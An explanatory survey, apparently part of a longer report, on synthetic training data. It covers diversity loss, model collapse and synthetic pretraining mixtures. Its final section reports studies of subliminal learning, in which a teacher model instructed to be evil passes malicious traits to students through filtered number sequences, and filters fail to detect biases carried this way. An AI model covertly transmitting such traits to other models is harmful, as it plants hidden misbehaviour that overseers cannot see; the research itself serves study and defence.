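A file compressor such as gzip shortens text by finding repeated patterns, so more regular text shrinks more. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) applied gzip to continuations of the same passages by people and by six models, choosing continuations of nearly equal length (466 to 489 words). The models' texts compressed more, and after about 20 sentences the gap widened as the texts got longer. Two of the six models were base versions of Llama 3, and their texts also differed from human writing. The instruction-trained versions were closer to human writing, which counts against the view that training after the base stage causes most of the narrowing.

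Hadad and colleagues found a similar gap between 9,279 Wikipedia pages and the corresponding pages of Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that an AI system produces largely by rewriting Wikipedia. The gap did not appear in short posts, where 20,000 posts from Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents, were slightly less compressible than 20,000 from Reddit. Hadad and colleagues suggest that short posts leave little room for regularities to build up, and that the agents' instructions may have encouraged a casual style.

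In *Artificial Hivemind*, the largest study of sameness across answers, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each of 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists to get a similarity score, which is 1 for identical answers. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. A decoding rule designed to increase variety, used with a temperature of 2, reduced the repetition only somewhat. In their best-known example, they described the answers to a request for a metaphor about time as falling into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

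In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this evidence is weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be low. Schaeffer and colleagues scored pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some repetition remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

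They also collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models and had another model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The many rarer images included a train, a glacier and a candle, but most of these came from answers that offered several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

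Neither group asked people for metaphors. Perhaps most people would also write about rivers, and the models' answers would then accurately reflect human habits.

Schaffelder and Gatt compare generated answers with human ones using perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. The median perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B was 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on answers from other small models and 7.0 on human answers. Llama could therefore predict text from a different company's model much more easily than text from people. The low temperature and the cutoff would have made all the generated answers easier to predict, so these numbers exaggerate the difference between what the models learned and what people write.

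### Varied texts in a uniform corpus

By some measures, models use more varied language than people. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) compared 120 essays by four versions of ChatGPT with 240 by people, all answering one question from an English test. The ChatGPT essays were more varied on all six measures. Two of the measures increase with length, and the ChatGPT essays were longer, but the other four account for length. In an average stretch of 50 words, people used about 38 different words, while the ChatGPT versions used between 41 and 45. The two newest versions were further from the human figure than the older ones.

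This is consistent with the findings about vocabulary, because each essay in a set can use a varied vocabulary while the essays resemble one another. Suppose 30 model essays all use the same 200 different words, while 30 human essays each use 130, of which 100 appear in every human essay and 30 appear in no other. Each model essay has the larger vocabulary, but the model essays contain 200 different words in total and the human essays contain 1,000.

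Huang and colleagues found that rewritten versions of real documents individually had a higher proportion of different words than the originals and used more synonyms for the same idea. As collections, however, the rewritten documents had fewer rare words. The Heaps curves that Schaffelder and Gatt fitted suggest a similar pattern. If the curves hold for small samples, which is uncertain, GPT-4o uses more distinct words than people in samples of up to roughly 4,700 words and fewer in larger ones.

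Preference training could produce texts that are each varied but similar to one another, since a rater sees one answer at a time. Raters may well mark down an essay that keeps repeating a word, but they can't tell that thousands of other essays use the same synonyms. The variety within each text is a poor guide to the variety of a whole collection meant to replace a natural corpus.

### What a careful researcher could fix

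An AI company can avoid two of the causes almost entirely by using the base versions of its own models, which have had no preference training, and sampling at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff. Generating more text solves much of the sampling problem but takes more compute. The model would still fit rare cases poorly and reflect any gaps in the natural data it learned from. A larger model trained on more text would still have trouble, but with rarer cases.

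If today's models still give too much probability to ill-formed sequences, as those of 2022 did, removing the cutoff will let in errors that no person would make along with the genuine rare cases. A filter that removes the errors is likely to remove some of the rare cases too, because both look improbable.

Published comparisons don't show how large the remaining loss would be. Most use chat models, often with a cutoff or a low temperature, so the losses they report are probably larger than a careful researcher's would be. A better test would sample a base model at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff and check how often it produces items known to be rare in a natural corpus. The company would also have to find out whether the missing items affect what a network learns.

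A researcher could also try to restore rare cases by listing rare items from the natural corpus and asking the model to write about each one. This would probably help, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increases the variety of answers. But the researcher would need the natural corpus to make the list, and in Huang and colleagues' experiment the model replaced rare words even when it was rewriting documents that contained them. The method also wouldn't restore rare items left off the list.

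## Repeated training on generated data

Companies collect training text from the web, and models now write a growing share of it, so each new model learns partly from the output of earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) is the best-known study of where this could lead. It defines "model collapse" as a process in which each model's output degrades the next one's training data. In early collapse, the models lose the tail of the natural data's distribution. In late collapse, they settle on a distribution that hardly resembles the original, often with much less variety.

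In the simplest version of the loop, a researcher trains a model on natural data, uses it to generate a dataset of the same size, trains the next model on that dataset alone, and repeats the last two steps. This is called the replace regime because each round's data replace all earlier data.

Shumailov and colleagues ran the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia articles. Training on the real articles cut the model's perplexity from 115 to 34 (lower is better). They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on what it wrote. When they prompted the models with a passage about medieval church towers, the first one wrote muddled sentences about cathedrals, and the last one, after nine rounds, listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

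The measured damage was milder than this example suggests. Shumailov and colleagues found that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when models were trained only on generated text, which still left them far better than an untrained model, whose perplexity was 115. When each round also included a random 10% of the real articles, performance fell only slightly. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined the curves in an earlier version of Shumailov's paper and found that perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

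The method used to generate the text probably contributed to the loss. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and picks the most probable one, so it discards rare wording in every round. They tested whether repeated phrases were the cause by penalising repetition, but perplexity then doubled. Their model was tiny by current standards, and the later experiments described below are not much closer to the scale of commercial models.

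### Shrinking variety

A simple case shows why variety falls. Suppose the natural data are numbers from a normal distribution with variance σ², and the generator estimates the mean and variance from n of them. Maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the sample most probable, estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample mean. The sample mean lies closer to the sample's own points than the true mean does, so this estimate is too small on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/n. The next generator learns from n numbers drawn from the first one, and the factor applies again. After k rounds the expected variance is

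((n − 1)/n)^k × σ²

After 50 rounds, about 39% of the variance is lost with n = 100, but only 0.005% would be lost with n = 1,000,000.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, and Shumailov and colleagues used this corrected estimate in their theorem. The average variance then stays at σ² in every round, but they proved that the variance of any single chain of models shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because errors multiply from round to round, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. With n = 100, the median chain keeps about 60% of its variance after 50 rounds, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average at σ². Maximum likelihood adds the bias to this effect, and the median chain then keeps only about 36%.

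The theorem also states that the expected distance between the original distribution and the generator's grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this comes from the mean, not the shrinking variance. The mean wanders because every sample mean misses its target slightly. In a master's thesis, *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) showed that this growth is misleading, since the distance settles at a finite value with probability 1. Only its average over all possible chains is infinite, because in rare chains the variance becomes huge and the mean wanders very far.

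Ott also showed that the variance shrinks to zero exactly when the sum 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … is infinite, where n₁, n₂ and so on are the sample sizes in successive rounds. Doubling the sample each round keeps the sum finite. Under maximum likelihood, a chain that starts with 100 points and doubles them every round never loses more than about 2% of its expected variance. If the chain instead adds 100 points each round, the sum is infinite, but it grows so slowly that the expected variance would take roughly 10^30 rounds to halve. A proof that a chain eventually collapses may therefore have no practical consequences.

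### Vanishing facts

Rare facts disappear much sooner. The previous section followed a fact that appears in one document in a million from a natural corpus of a million documents to a single generated copy. The calculation extends to any number of rounds, as long as every corpus has the same size and each generator reproduces observed frequencies exactly. Each mention of the fact in one corpus leads to one mention in the next on average, but the actual number varies and is often zero. The fact is gone once the descendants of every mention have died out. If q_k is the probability that this has happened after k rounds, then

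q_(k+1) = e^(q_k − 1), starting from q_0 = 0

If the natural corpus counts as round one, the probability that the fact is gone is 37%, 53%, 63%, 69% and 73% after rounds one to five, and 84% after round ten.

The expected number of mentions per fact stays at one, so the facts that survive must be mentioned more often, an average of 3.7 times each after five rounds. If the natural documents contained 10,000 such facts, the fifth corpus would still have about 10,000 mentions, but of only about 2,700 different facts. A researcher who checked only what share of the corpus deals with obscure facts would miss this loss.

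If every corpus in the chain had ten million documents, the probability of losing the fact by round five would drop from 73% to about 4%, but even rarer facts would remain at risk.

Under the same assumptions, Shumailov and colleagues proved that a chain must eventually produce only one outcome. The expected number of rounds before this happens grows in proportion to the size of the corpus. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But rare facts disappear within a few rounds, however long total collapse takes.

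### Learning curves with a missing tail

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, asked how a lost tail affects what a later model can learn. Their simplest learner memorises. Every item has one correct label, and the learner gets an item right only if it has seen that item before. The items follow a power law, so the one at rank i has a probability proportional to i^(−β). After T natural items, the error falls in proportion to T^(−(β−1)/β). If the learner instead trains on a generator that never produces anything below rank k, the error becomes, up to constants,

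T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1))

Adding data shrinks only the first term of the error. With β = 1.5 and k = 10,000, the missing items make up about 0.8% of natural data, so the error never falls below that. The learning curve flattens at around k^β items, or one million here.

This can happen even if the generator has no deliberate cutoff. A generator trained on T₀ natural items has mostly seen only the items down to about rank T₀^(1/β), and further generated data stop helping once there are about T₀ generated items. The data-processing inequality implies that some such limit exists, and this result shows roughly where it lies for one kind of learner.

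A low sampling temperature makes the tail steeper without cutting it off. The learner's error then falls as T^(−(β−1)/β′), where T is the amount of generated data and β′ is the steeper exponent. In the example, β′ is about 2.14 at a temperature of 0.7, and ten times as much generated data would cut the error by 42%, compared with 54% for natural data.

Each further round adds another copy of the second term, so the error grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Dohmatob and colleagues checked this pattern on Meta's 2023 language model Llama 2 7B, trained further on Wikipedia text, and on a small network that learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Random pairs rarely have a large greatest common divisor, so each large divisor is a rare skill that can be tested separately. The network trained on generated examples never learned some of the divisors that the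 network trained on clean examples did.

Mixing in natural data ends the plateau. If a share π of the training items is natural, the error starts falling again after about k^β/π items. In the example, with π at 1%, this takes 100 million items, of which one million are natural. The learner has to train on about as many natural items as the generator did before it learns what the generator missed. These results hold when every item has one fixed label. With noisier data, the plateau is less sharp.

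*Strong Model Collapse*, a later paper by some of the same people, goes further. Schaeffer and colleagues quote it as claiming that mixing in natural data does not generally prevent collapse unless the share of generated data shrinks towards zero. To see how this can be true, suppose 1% of the numbers in a dataset come from a generator whose mean is off by a tenth of a standard deviation. The estimated mean will be biased by a thousandth of a standard deviation however large the dataset grows, so the learning curve flattens. But sampling error falls to that size only at about a million data points, so the bias would hardly matter in much smaller datasets.

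The claim depends on the generator's error staying the same as the dataset grows, and on the learner being unable to tell natural items from generated ones. Neither has to be true for a researcher who runs the generator and can label the generated data, give them less weight, or fit a better generator when more natural data arrive.

### Keeping the earlier data

In the accumulate regime, each new model trains on the natural data plus the data generated in all previous rounds. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Gerstgrasser and others found in 2024 experiments that the loss on natural data kept growing when each round's data replaced the previous round's, and stopped growing when the data accumulated. Two later papers proved this for simplified models. Joshua Kazdan, who led one of them, is also the second author of the position paper, so the position paper is partly a defence of work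 by one of its own authors.

Ott's thesis gives a clear version of the proof for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. Each round has T new examples, labelled by the previous model with random noise of variance σ². Under replacement, the expected error after n rounds is

n × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

and grows for ever. Under accumulation it is

σ²d × Σ 1/(j(jT − d − 1)), summed over rounds j = 1 to n

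With ten inputs, 1,000 examples a round and σ² = 1, both errors start at 0.010. The first reaches 0.51 after 50 rounds, and the second never goes above 0.017.

The difference arises because the new batch in round j makes up only 1/j of the pool, so its noise moves the model 1/j as much and adds 1/j² as much variance. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches π²/6, or about 1.64. When T is much larger than d, the final error is therefore at most about 1.64 times the error after one round of natural data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same factor when every round reuses the same inputs, as did Amin and colleagues for a learner that averages all its samples.

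Replacement assumes that the natural data disappear after the first round, which Schaeffer and colleagues call highly unrealistic, because nobody deletes the data on the internet after training a model. Accumulation assumes that the natural data stay and that the trainer can train on an ever larger pool. By round 50 of Ott's example, the model trains on 50 times as much data as at the start, and only 2% of it is natural. A trainer with a fixed compute budget would sample from the pool. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the loss seems to level off in this case too, although nobody had proved it when they wrote.

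These bounds concern the average loss, which is a poor guide to the tail. With accumulation, the rare fact above stays in the pool for good if it appears in the natural corpus, so the probability of losing it remains at 37% instead of climbing to 73%. A fact that the natural corpus never contained stays missing, because a generator that copies observed frequencies can't produce it.

### What people mean by collapse

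Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. The term can mean that the loss on natural data rises sharply, that it rises at all, or that it grows without limit over the rounds of training. It can also mean that the variance shrinks to zero, that distinct groups in the data vanish or blur together, or that the tail disappears. The other two definitions are that models start to produce things that could not occur in natural data, and that extra generated data reduce the loss at a different rate than natural data would.

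These differences have led researchers to draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and others repeatedly trained an image generator on faces that included its own output. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and others cited the same figure as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Similarly, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the OPT-125m experiment shows no collapse if the word means an ever-growing loss or a vanishing tail, although it does if the word means that models invent text the first model would never have written.

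Xie and Hu's survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable without natural data and as generally considered irreversible. Collapse is inevitable in the discrete case that Shumailov and colleagues analysed, although it may take an extremely large number of rounds. It is harder to accept that collapse is irreversible, because anyone who still has the natural data can train a new model on them.

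Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that commercial models will not suffer a catastrophic or ever-growing loss. They argue that companies train on more and better data each time, as Meta did with Llama, whose training data grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion in three versions. But they expect some of the tail of the natural distribution to disappear and say that nobody knows how much. This part of the forecast matters more for an automated researcher, because an experiment may depend on the tail even when the average loss looks fine.

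### Conditions for stability

Accumulation does not help every procedure that uses generated data. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied screening, in which a researcher with thousands of possible variables first picks those that seem related to the outcome and fits a model only to them. One of their datasets has 71 observations of 4,088 gene measurements. When each model labels the data for the next, the labels drift, and screening begins to choose different variables. Once screening drops a relevant variable, later models cannot use it, however well they are trained.

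Zhang and Chen showed that accumulation can prevent this only if the pooled labels still rank the relevant variables above the others and the pool grows large enough to detect that ranking. A larger pool can't correct a ranking that has already reversed. Replacing a fixed share of the labels with real ones in every round preserves part of the original signal, but the sample doesn't grow, so weak signals stay hard to detect.

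Schaeffer and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Bertrand and others, in which the loss stays bounded if the first model is good enough, natural data make up at least a fixed share of the training data, and each model continues training from its predecessor. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues know, no leading AI company trains its models that way.

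Diffusion models trained repeatedly on generated data drift from the natural data even when a fixed share of each round's data is natural and the rest comes from the previous model. These models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Engineers stop slightly early because the network's estimates become unstable near the end, so a little noise remains in every output. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) proved in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* that stopping early is enough to cause this drift, even if each network learns perfectly. The models converge on a mixture of copies of the natural data, some noisier than others.

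They also calculated which features survive. The mean is a statistic of order 1, variances and covariances are of order 2, and higher orders describe finer details such as the shape of the tail. If t is the point at which the process stops, then in the long run the amount by which a statistic of order m differs from its value for pure noise shrinks to this fraction of its true size:

αe^(−mt/2) / (1 − (1 − α)e^(−mt/2))

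If t is 0.01, a single round preserves 99% of the difference at order 2 and 90% at order 20, while repeated rounds with 10% natural data preserve 91% at order 2 and 49% at order 20. A check of means and covariances would therefore miss most of the loss.

Khelifa and colleagues proposed letting the process run a little closer to the end in each round, and proved that the drift then disappears in the long run if the networks make no other errors. They demonstrated this on a two-dimensional toy distribution. They also trained real networks for eight rounds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The generated images lost fine detail fastest when the share of natural data was small. Stopping early can't explain this loss because it adds fine-grained noise, so they attribute the loss to the networks' learning errors.

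### Forecasting which groups survive

If researchers could predict these losses with little compute, they would not need to run the loop. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) tried to predict them for a rare group within a dataset. In each round, they trained a new generator on 128 examples, some natural and some from the previous generator, with random noise added to some of the generated ones. They wanted to predict the probability that, after six rounds, the core of the group (its most typical members) would fall below half its natural share.

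Running enough complete loops to answer this for every setting would take tens of thousands of training runs. Zhang and colleagues instead trained many generators for a single round, starting from different numbers of rare examples, and recorded what each produced. They then calculated the probability of each possible count in the next round and chained these probabilities to forecast later rounds. They finalized their forecasts before running any of the complete loops used to test them.

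In tests of ten kinds of generator on two-dimensional data, the forecast probability was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average for nine of them. It was off by 16.4 points for the other, the standard version of DDIM, a deterministic way of sampling from diffusion models. DDIM produced more outliers with each round, until they made up 47% of its samples in the rare group's region. Measurements of single rounds did not capture this build-up. Cutting the sampling process short reduced the error to 4.9 points.

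A test with images of clothing shows how a classifier's counts can hide the loss of typical examples. The data were mostly T-shirts, with 20% bags. After six rounds with added noise, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their natural share. The noise had blurred the real bags and pushed T-shirts across the classifier's boundary, so that they were counted as bags. In this setting, the most typical bags fell below half their natural share in 35.4% of the loops, and Zhang and colleagues had predicted 34.6%.

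In a version without added noise, 5,694 single-round training runs gave an average error of 4.0 points, compared with 6.4 points for interpolating between complete loops, which took 18,816 runs. Calculation therefore replaced much of the experimental work, which is encouraging for the idea that an automated researcher could do the same. But the method still needed thousands of training runs, and its measurements didn't carry over to new conditions. When Zhang and colleagues reused their noise-free measurements for the noisy images, the forecast was 8.8% instead of 35.4%. The method also requires someone to name the rare group in advance, so it misses groups that nobody thought to check.

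### One simulation or a chain of them

An automated researcher who wants to replace a single experiment needs only one generator fitted to the natural corpus, which is one round of the loop. The generator will miss some rare cases, for the reasons given in the previous section, but the loss doesn't have to compound, because the next generator can be trained on the stored corpus. Ten thousand simulated experiments that use the same generator are still only one round away from the natural data, but they share its gaps, so agreement among them is weak evidence that the results would hold on natural data.

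Simulations form a chain when the output of one feeds the next. Suppose a researcher plans ten improvements to a model and tests each on text written by the model from the previous step. By the last step, a fact that appeared about once in the natural corpus would most likely be gone. A researcher who wants to know how models will behave after several generations of learning from each other's output also has to simulate a chain.

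Periodically refitting the generator to natural data limits the damage. In the example with 100 points and maximum likelihood, if a researcher refits the generator to a fresh natural sample every ten rounds, the expected variance never falls more than about 10% below that of the natural data. This is easy to do for text but much harder in fields such as robotics, where natural data are scarce.

The screening result points to a risk in a different kind of chain, where a researcher uses generated data to decide which features matter and leaves the others out of the next simulation. The researcher can lose a relevant feature at the first step. Generating more data will not restore it, and nothing in the later simulations would reveal that it was missing.

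Relying on the natural corpus also becomes harder as it ages. Shumailov and colleagues argue that companies that collected web text before language models became popular have an advantage, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that the leading companies already hold such text. But these archives contain no facts about later events, and the newer text that does is mixed with generated text.

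## Why useful synthetic training data need not resemble natural data

Language models now learn partly from text generated by other models, and they keep improving. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data curation company DatologyAI, lists Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers reported substantial use of rewritten web text or clear gains from it. This looks like the best available evidence to someone who thinks a generator could stand in for natural data.

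Generated text can be useful for training because it differs from natural text. A physics textbook teaches mechanics better than a random sample of web pages that mention mechanics, but it would be a poor source for estimating how often people on the web confuse mass with weight. An automated researcher who wants to skip an experiment by using synthetic data needs the data to match the relevant statistics of natural data, and usefulness for training doesn't show that it does.

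### Rewriting, seeding and checking

Developers rewrite web text by prompting a model to restate archived pages in another form. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to rewrite pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. One prompt asked for clear, well-organised English like Wikipedia's, and another asked for questions and answers. They filtered the output lightly and shuffled it together with unaltered pages.

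*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) turns each natural document into several Wikipedia-style articles by sampling at a temperature of 1. Training then alternates between a stream of natural documents and a stream that contains both the rewrites and the originals. The rewrites average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for documents in the source collection, so a typical rewrite condenses its source or leaves things out.

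A developer can also give the model only a topic and have it write something new. Kang and colleagues took keywords and outlines from Common Crawl pages and prompted Mistral 7B to write textbook chapters on them for various audiences, often with exercises. Microsoft's phi models made this approach famous in 2023. According to DatologyAI, phi models with fewer than two billion parameters (adjustable numbers) beat models up to ten times their size. But Kang and colleagues note that Microsoft conceded in its report on a later version, Phi-4, that such data can leave a model short of facts and more likely to make things up. DatologyAI says rewriting has since become the dominant method.

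If a program can check the answers, a model can also produce its own exercises and solutions. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system of this kind called STaR. The model writes solutions to mathematics problems, a program discards those with wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. For code, the checker can run tests.

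The checker adds information that the model did not have. Suppose the model solves a problem correctly in one attempt out of eight. Learning that a particular attempt is correct gives the model log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the average over both acceptances and rejections is about 0.54 bits per verdict. In terms of the data-processing inequality, the checker is an extra source of information, which is why training a model on its own checked solutions can improve its mathematics.

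Checking answers also makes the data less like natural data. People make mistakes when they solve problems, and a perfect checker removes every solution with a wrong answer, so the KL divergence D(human ‖ checked) is infinite. Some bad reasoning still passes. If 10% of attempts are sound and another 5% reach the right answer by luck, a third of the accepted solutions are unsound.

### Changing the synthetic share

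Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models of up to three billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, varying the share of synthetic text, and measured their loss on held-out natural English text. Models trained only on rewritten pages did about as well as models trained on Common Crawl, while models trained only on synthetic textbooks did clearly worse. Mixtures did better than either kind of synthetic text alone. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone.

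Textbooks were harder to use. For a one-billion-parameter model, a mixture with one third textbook text overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a mixture with two thirds stayed behind. The advantage of the one-third mixture also seemed to fade as models got larger.

In a finer search with about 400 more models, the best share of Wikipedia-style rewrites was around 30% at every size tested. The shares listed for this search go straight from 20% to 50%, so the 30% figure is approximate. The comparison also favours synthetic data somewhat, because the web text was unfiltered, whereas AI companies filter theirs heavily.

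DatologyAI sells the method, so its results deserve the usual caution. It trained models of one, three and eight billion parameters on 60% web text and 40% synthetic text, and averaged their scores on 14 standard tests. After training on 180 billion tokens, the largest model scored 63.7%, against 56.6% for one trained on web text alone. A model trained on a mixture with Nvidia's public synthetic data scored 61.1%. Some of the gain over web text probably came from choosing good pages to rewrite, since DatologyAI rewrote a selected subset of pages and the web text had received minimal curation.

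Du and colleagues found a limit when they fine-tuned models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on five tasks, replacing up to half of the training examples with unchecked examples from the model itself. They report little harm when up to 20% of the examples were replaced and clear harm from 30%. The study is hard to rely on because it gives two accuracies, 19.3% and 23.8%, for what appears to be the same mathematics condition at 30%. The models also had less natural data as the share of generated examples rose.

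### Why the gains do not show fidelity

DatologyAI ran smaller experiments that separate imitation from improvement. Each model had about one billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. In most runs, half the tokens were web text selected for quality, and the other half varied. The scores are averages over the same 14 tests.

| What the model trained on | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of selected web text, seen twice | 45.5% |
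| 20 billion different tokens of selected web text | 46.2% |
| Selected web text and generated continuations of it | 46.2% |
| Selected web text and summaries of it | 46.7% |
| Selected web text and random web pages | 45.6% |
| Selected web text and rewritten random web pages | 48.6% |
| Selected web text and rewrites of the same text | 49.2% |
| Selected web text and DatologyAI's own synthetic data | 50.4% |

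The continuations are the closest thing here to a stand-in for natural data. DatologyAI gave Llama 3.1 8B parts of web documents and prompted it to continue them in the same style. A model trained with these continuations got exactly the same average score as one trained only on natural text. This is weak evidence that the two corpora are alike, because the average is barely sensitive to differences between corpora. Halving the amount of distinct natural text lowered it by only 0.7 points. DatologyAI also points out that Llama had learned from far more than 20 billion tokens and could have put some of that knowledge into its continuations.

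The large gains came from text that deliberately differs from web text. Rewriting random pages raised the score by three points over using the same pages unchanged. Much of the web consists of personal blogs, product pages and news, whereas the tests consist mostly of questions. DatologyAI estimates that less than 2.7% of web text is conversational. Rewriting a page as questions and answers brings it closer to the test format, and summarising it gives it more facts per token.

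Kang and colleagues found that word frequencies in Common Crawl were closer to those in the test text, measured by KL divergence, than those in the synthetic sets, yet the mixtures trained better models. Words that were common in the test text but rare in a training set, such as the Danish "hvor", raised the loss, and no training set covered all such words. On average, the benefits of rewriting outweighed this harm.

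If the benefit of synthetic data came from modelling natural text accurately, larger generators should have produced better training data, because larger models usually predict natural text better. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models of three, eight and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages. The eight-billion model's rewrites were more useful for training than the three-billion model's, but the 70-billion model's were no better, and its Wikipedia-style rewrites were worse. This is only suggestive, because the models were prompted to rewrite pages rather than to reproduce the web.

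All of these mixtures also depend on natural data. Most of the tokens in the best ones are natural, and the rewrites take their content from natural pages. Even the textbooks start from keywords found on the web, and their facts come from what the generator learned in training. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well a network would perform if a generator had to supply everything.

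### Traits that pass through numbers

Generated data can also carry unintended traces of their generator. In 2025, Alex Cloud and others reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when nothing in that output refers to the trait. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction. They asked the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each. When the teacher was instructed to love wolves and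 both models were Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

Worse traits can pass in the same way. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to be evil and trained student models on number sequences it generated. Other language models judged 10.7% of a student's answers to open questions unsafe after training on 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a student whose teacher had no such instruction.

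Cloud and others explained the effect by the initial weights, the numbers that training adjusts. According to Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, their explanation requires teacher and student to start from the same ones. The reasoning takes a few lines. Suppose a small change Δ to the original weights gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J holds the rate at which each output changes with each weight. A student that starts from the original weights and takes a small step to reduce the squared difference changes its weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and Δ is

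ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about, and nearly always moves towards it. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and the overlap can have either sign. In the number experiments an instruction gives the teacher its trait and the weights stay as they were, so the argument applies to them only by analogy.

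Most measurements fit this explanation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, found that 29.55% of a student's answers were malicious when it shared a misbehaving teacher's initial weights, and that traits passed much more weakly between different models. But Dong and colleagues told a Qwen model that it was GPT, removed every mention of the name from its output, and trained Gemma, a Google model, on 100,000 examples. Gemma then ranked GPT first among its possible identities. So different starting weights weaken the effect but don't reliably prevent it.

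### What a reader of samples would miss

Liu and colleagues give a useful account of where the trait is in the data. For each number sequence r, they compute how much more probable the instruction makes it:

G(r) = log P(r | instruction) − log P(r | no instruction)

G can be negative for a single sequence. Its average over the teacher's own output equals the KL divergence between the two distributions, so the average is positive whenever the instruction changes the numbers at all. If the average were 0.01 nats, no single sequence would identify the teacher, but 10,000 sequences would contain about 100 nats of evidence. Anyone who knew both distributions could tell which teacher had written them, with odds of roughly 10^43 to one.

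Dong and colleagues found that more examples also make the trait more specific. After 1,000 examples, the intended animal stood out above all others in only two of 16 cases, and students of a teacher that favoured tigers might favour lions. After 40,000 examples, the intended animal stood out in 14 cases. Repeating a small set of examples did not do the same, so a researcher who inspects only a small pilot run may miss the full dataset's effect.

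How far this extends to ordinary training is uncertain. Nief and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. The effect was strongest for corrections of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In the wolf experiment, the 50.4% fell to 12.9% when they left out the standard opening that the student had seen during training. The studies by Dong and by Liu also used LoRA. None of these papers trained a network from scratch on such data, though an automated researcher would more often want to simulate that kind of training.

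A related effect does not require the teacher and student to be similar models. Jürß and Liò describe work by Andrew Draganov and others, who had biased teachers write concise answers to open-ended requests and then removed every mention of the bias. Students from other model families still picked up the bias, and none of the filters the researchers tried could reliably detect it, even when the filter's designer knew what it was.

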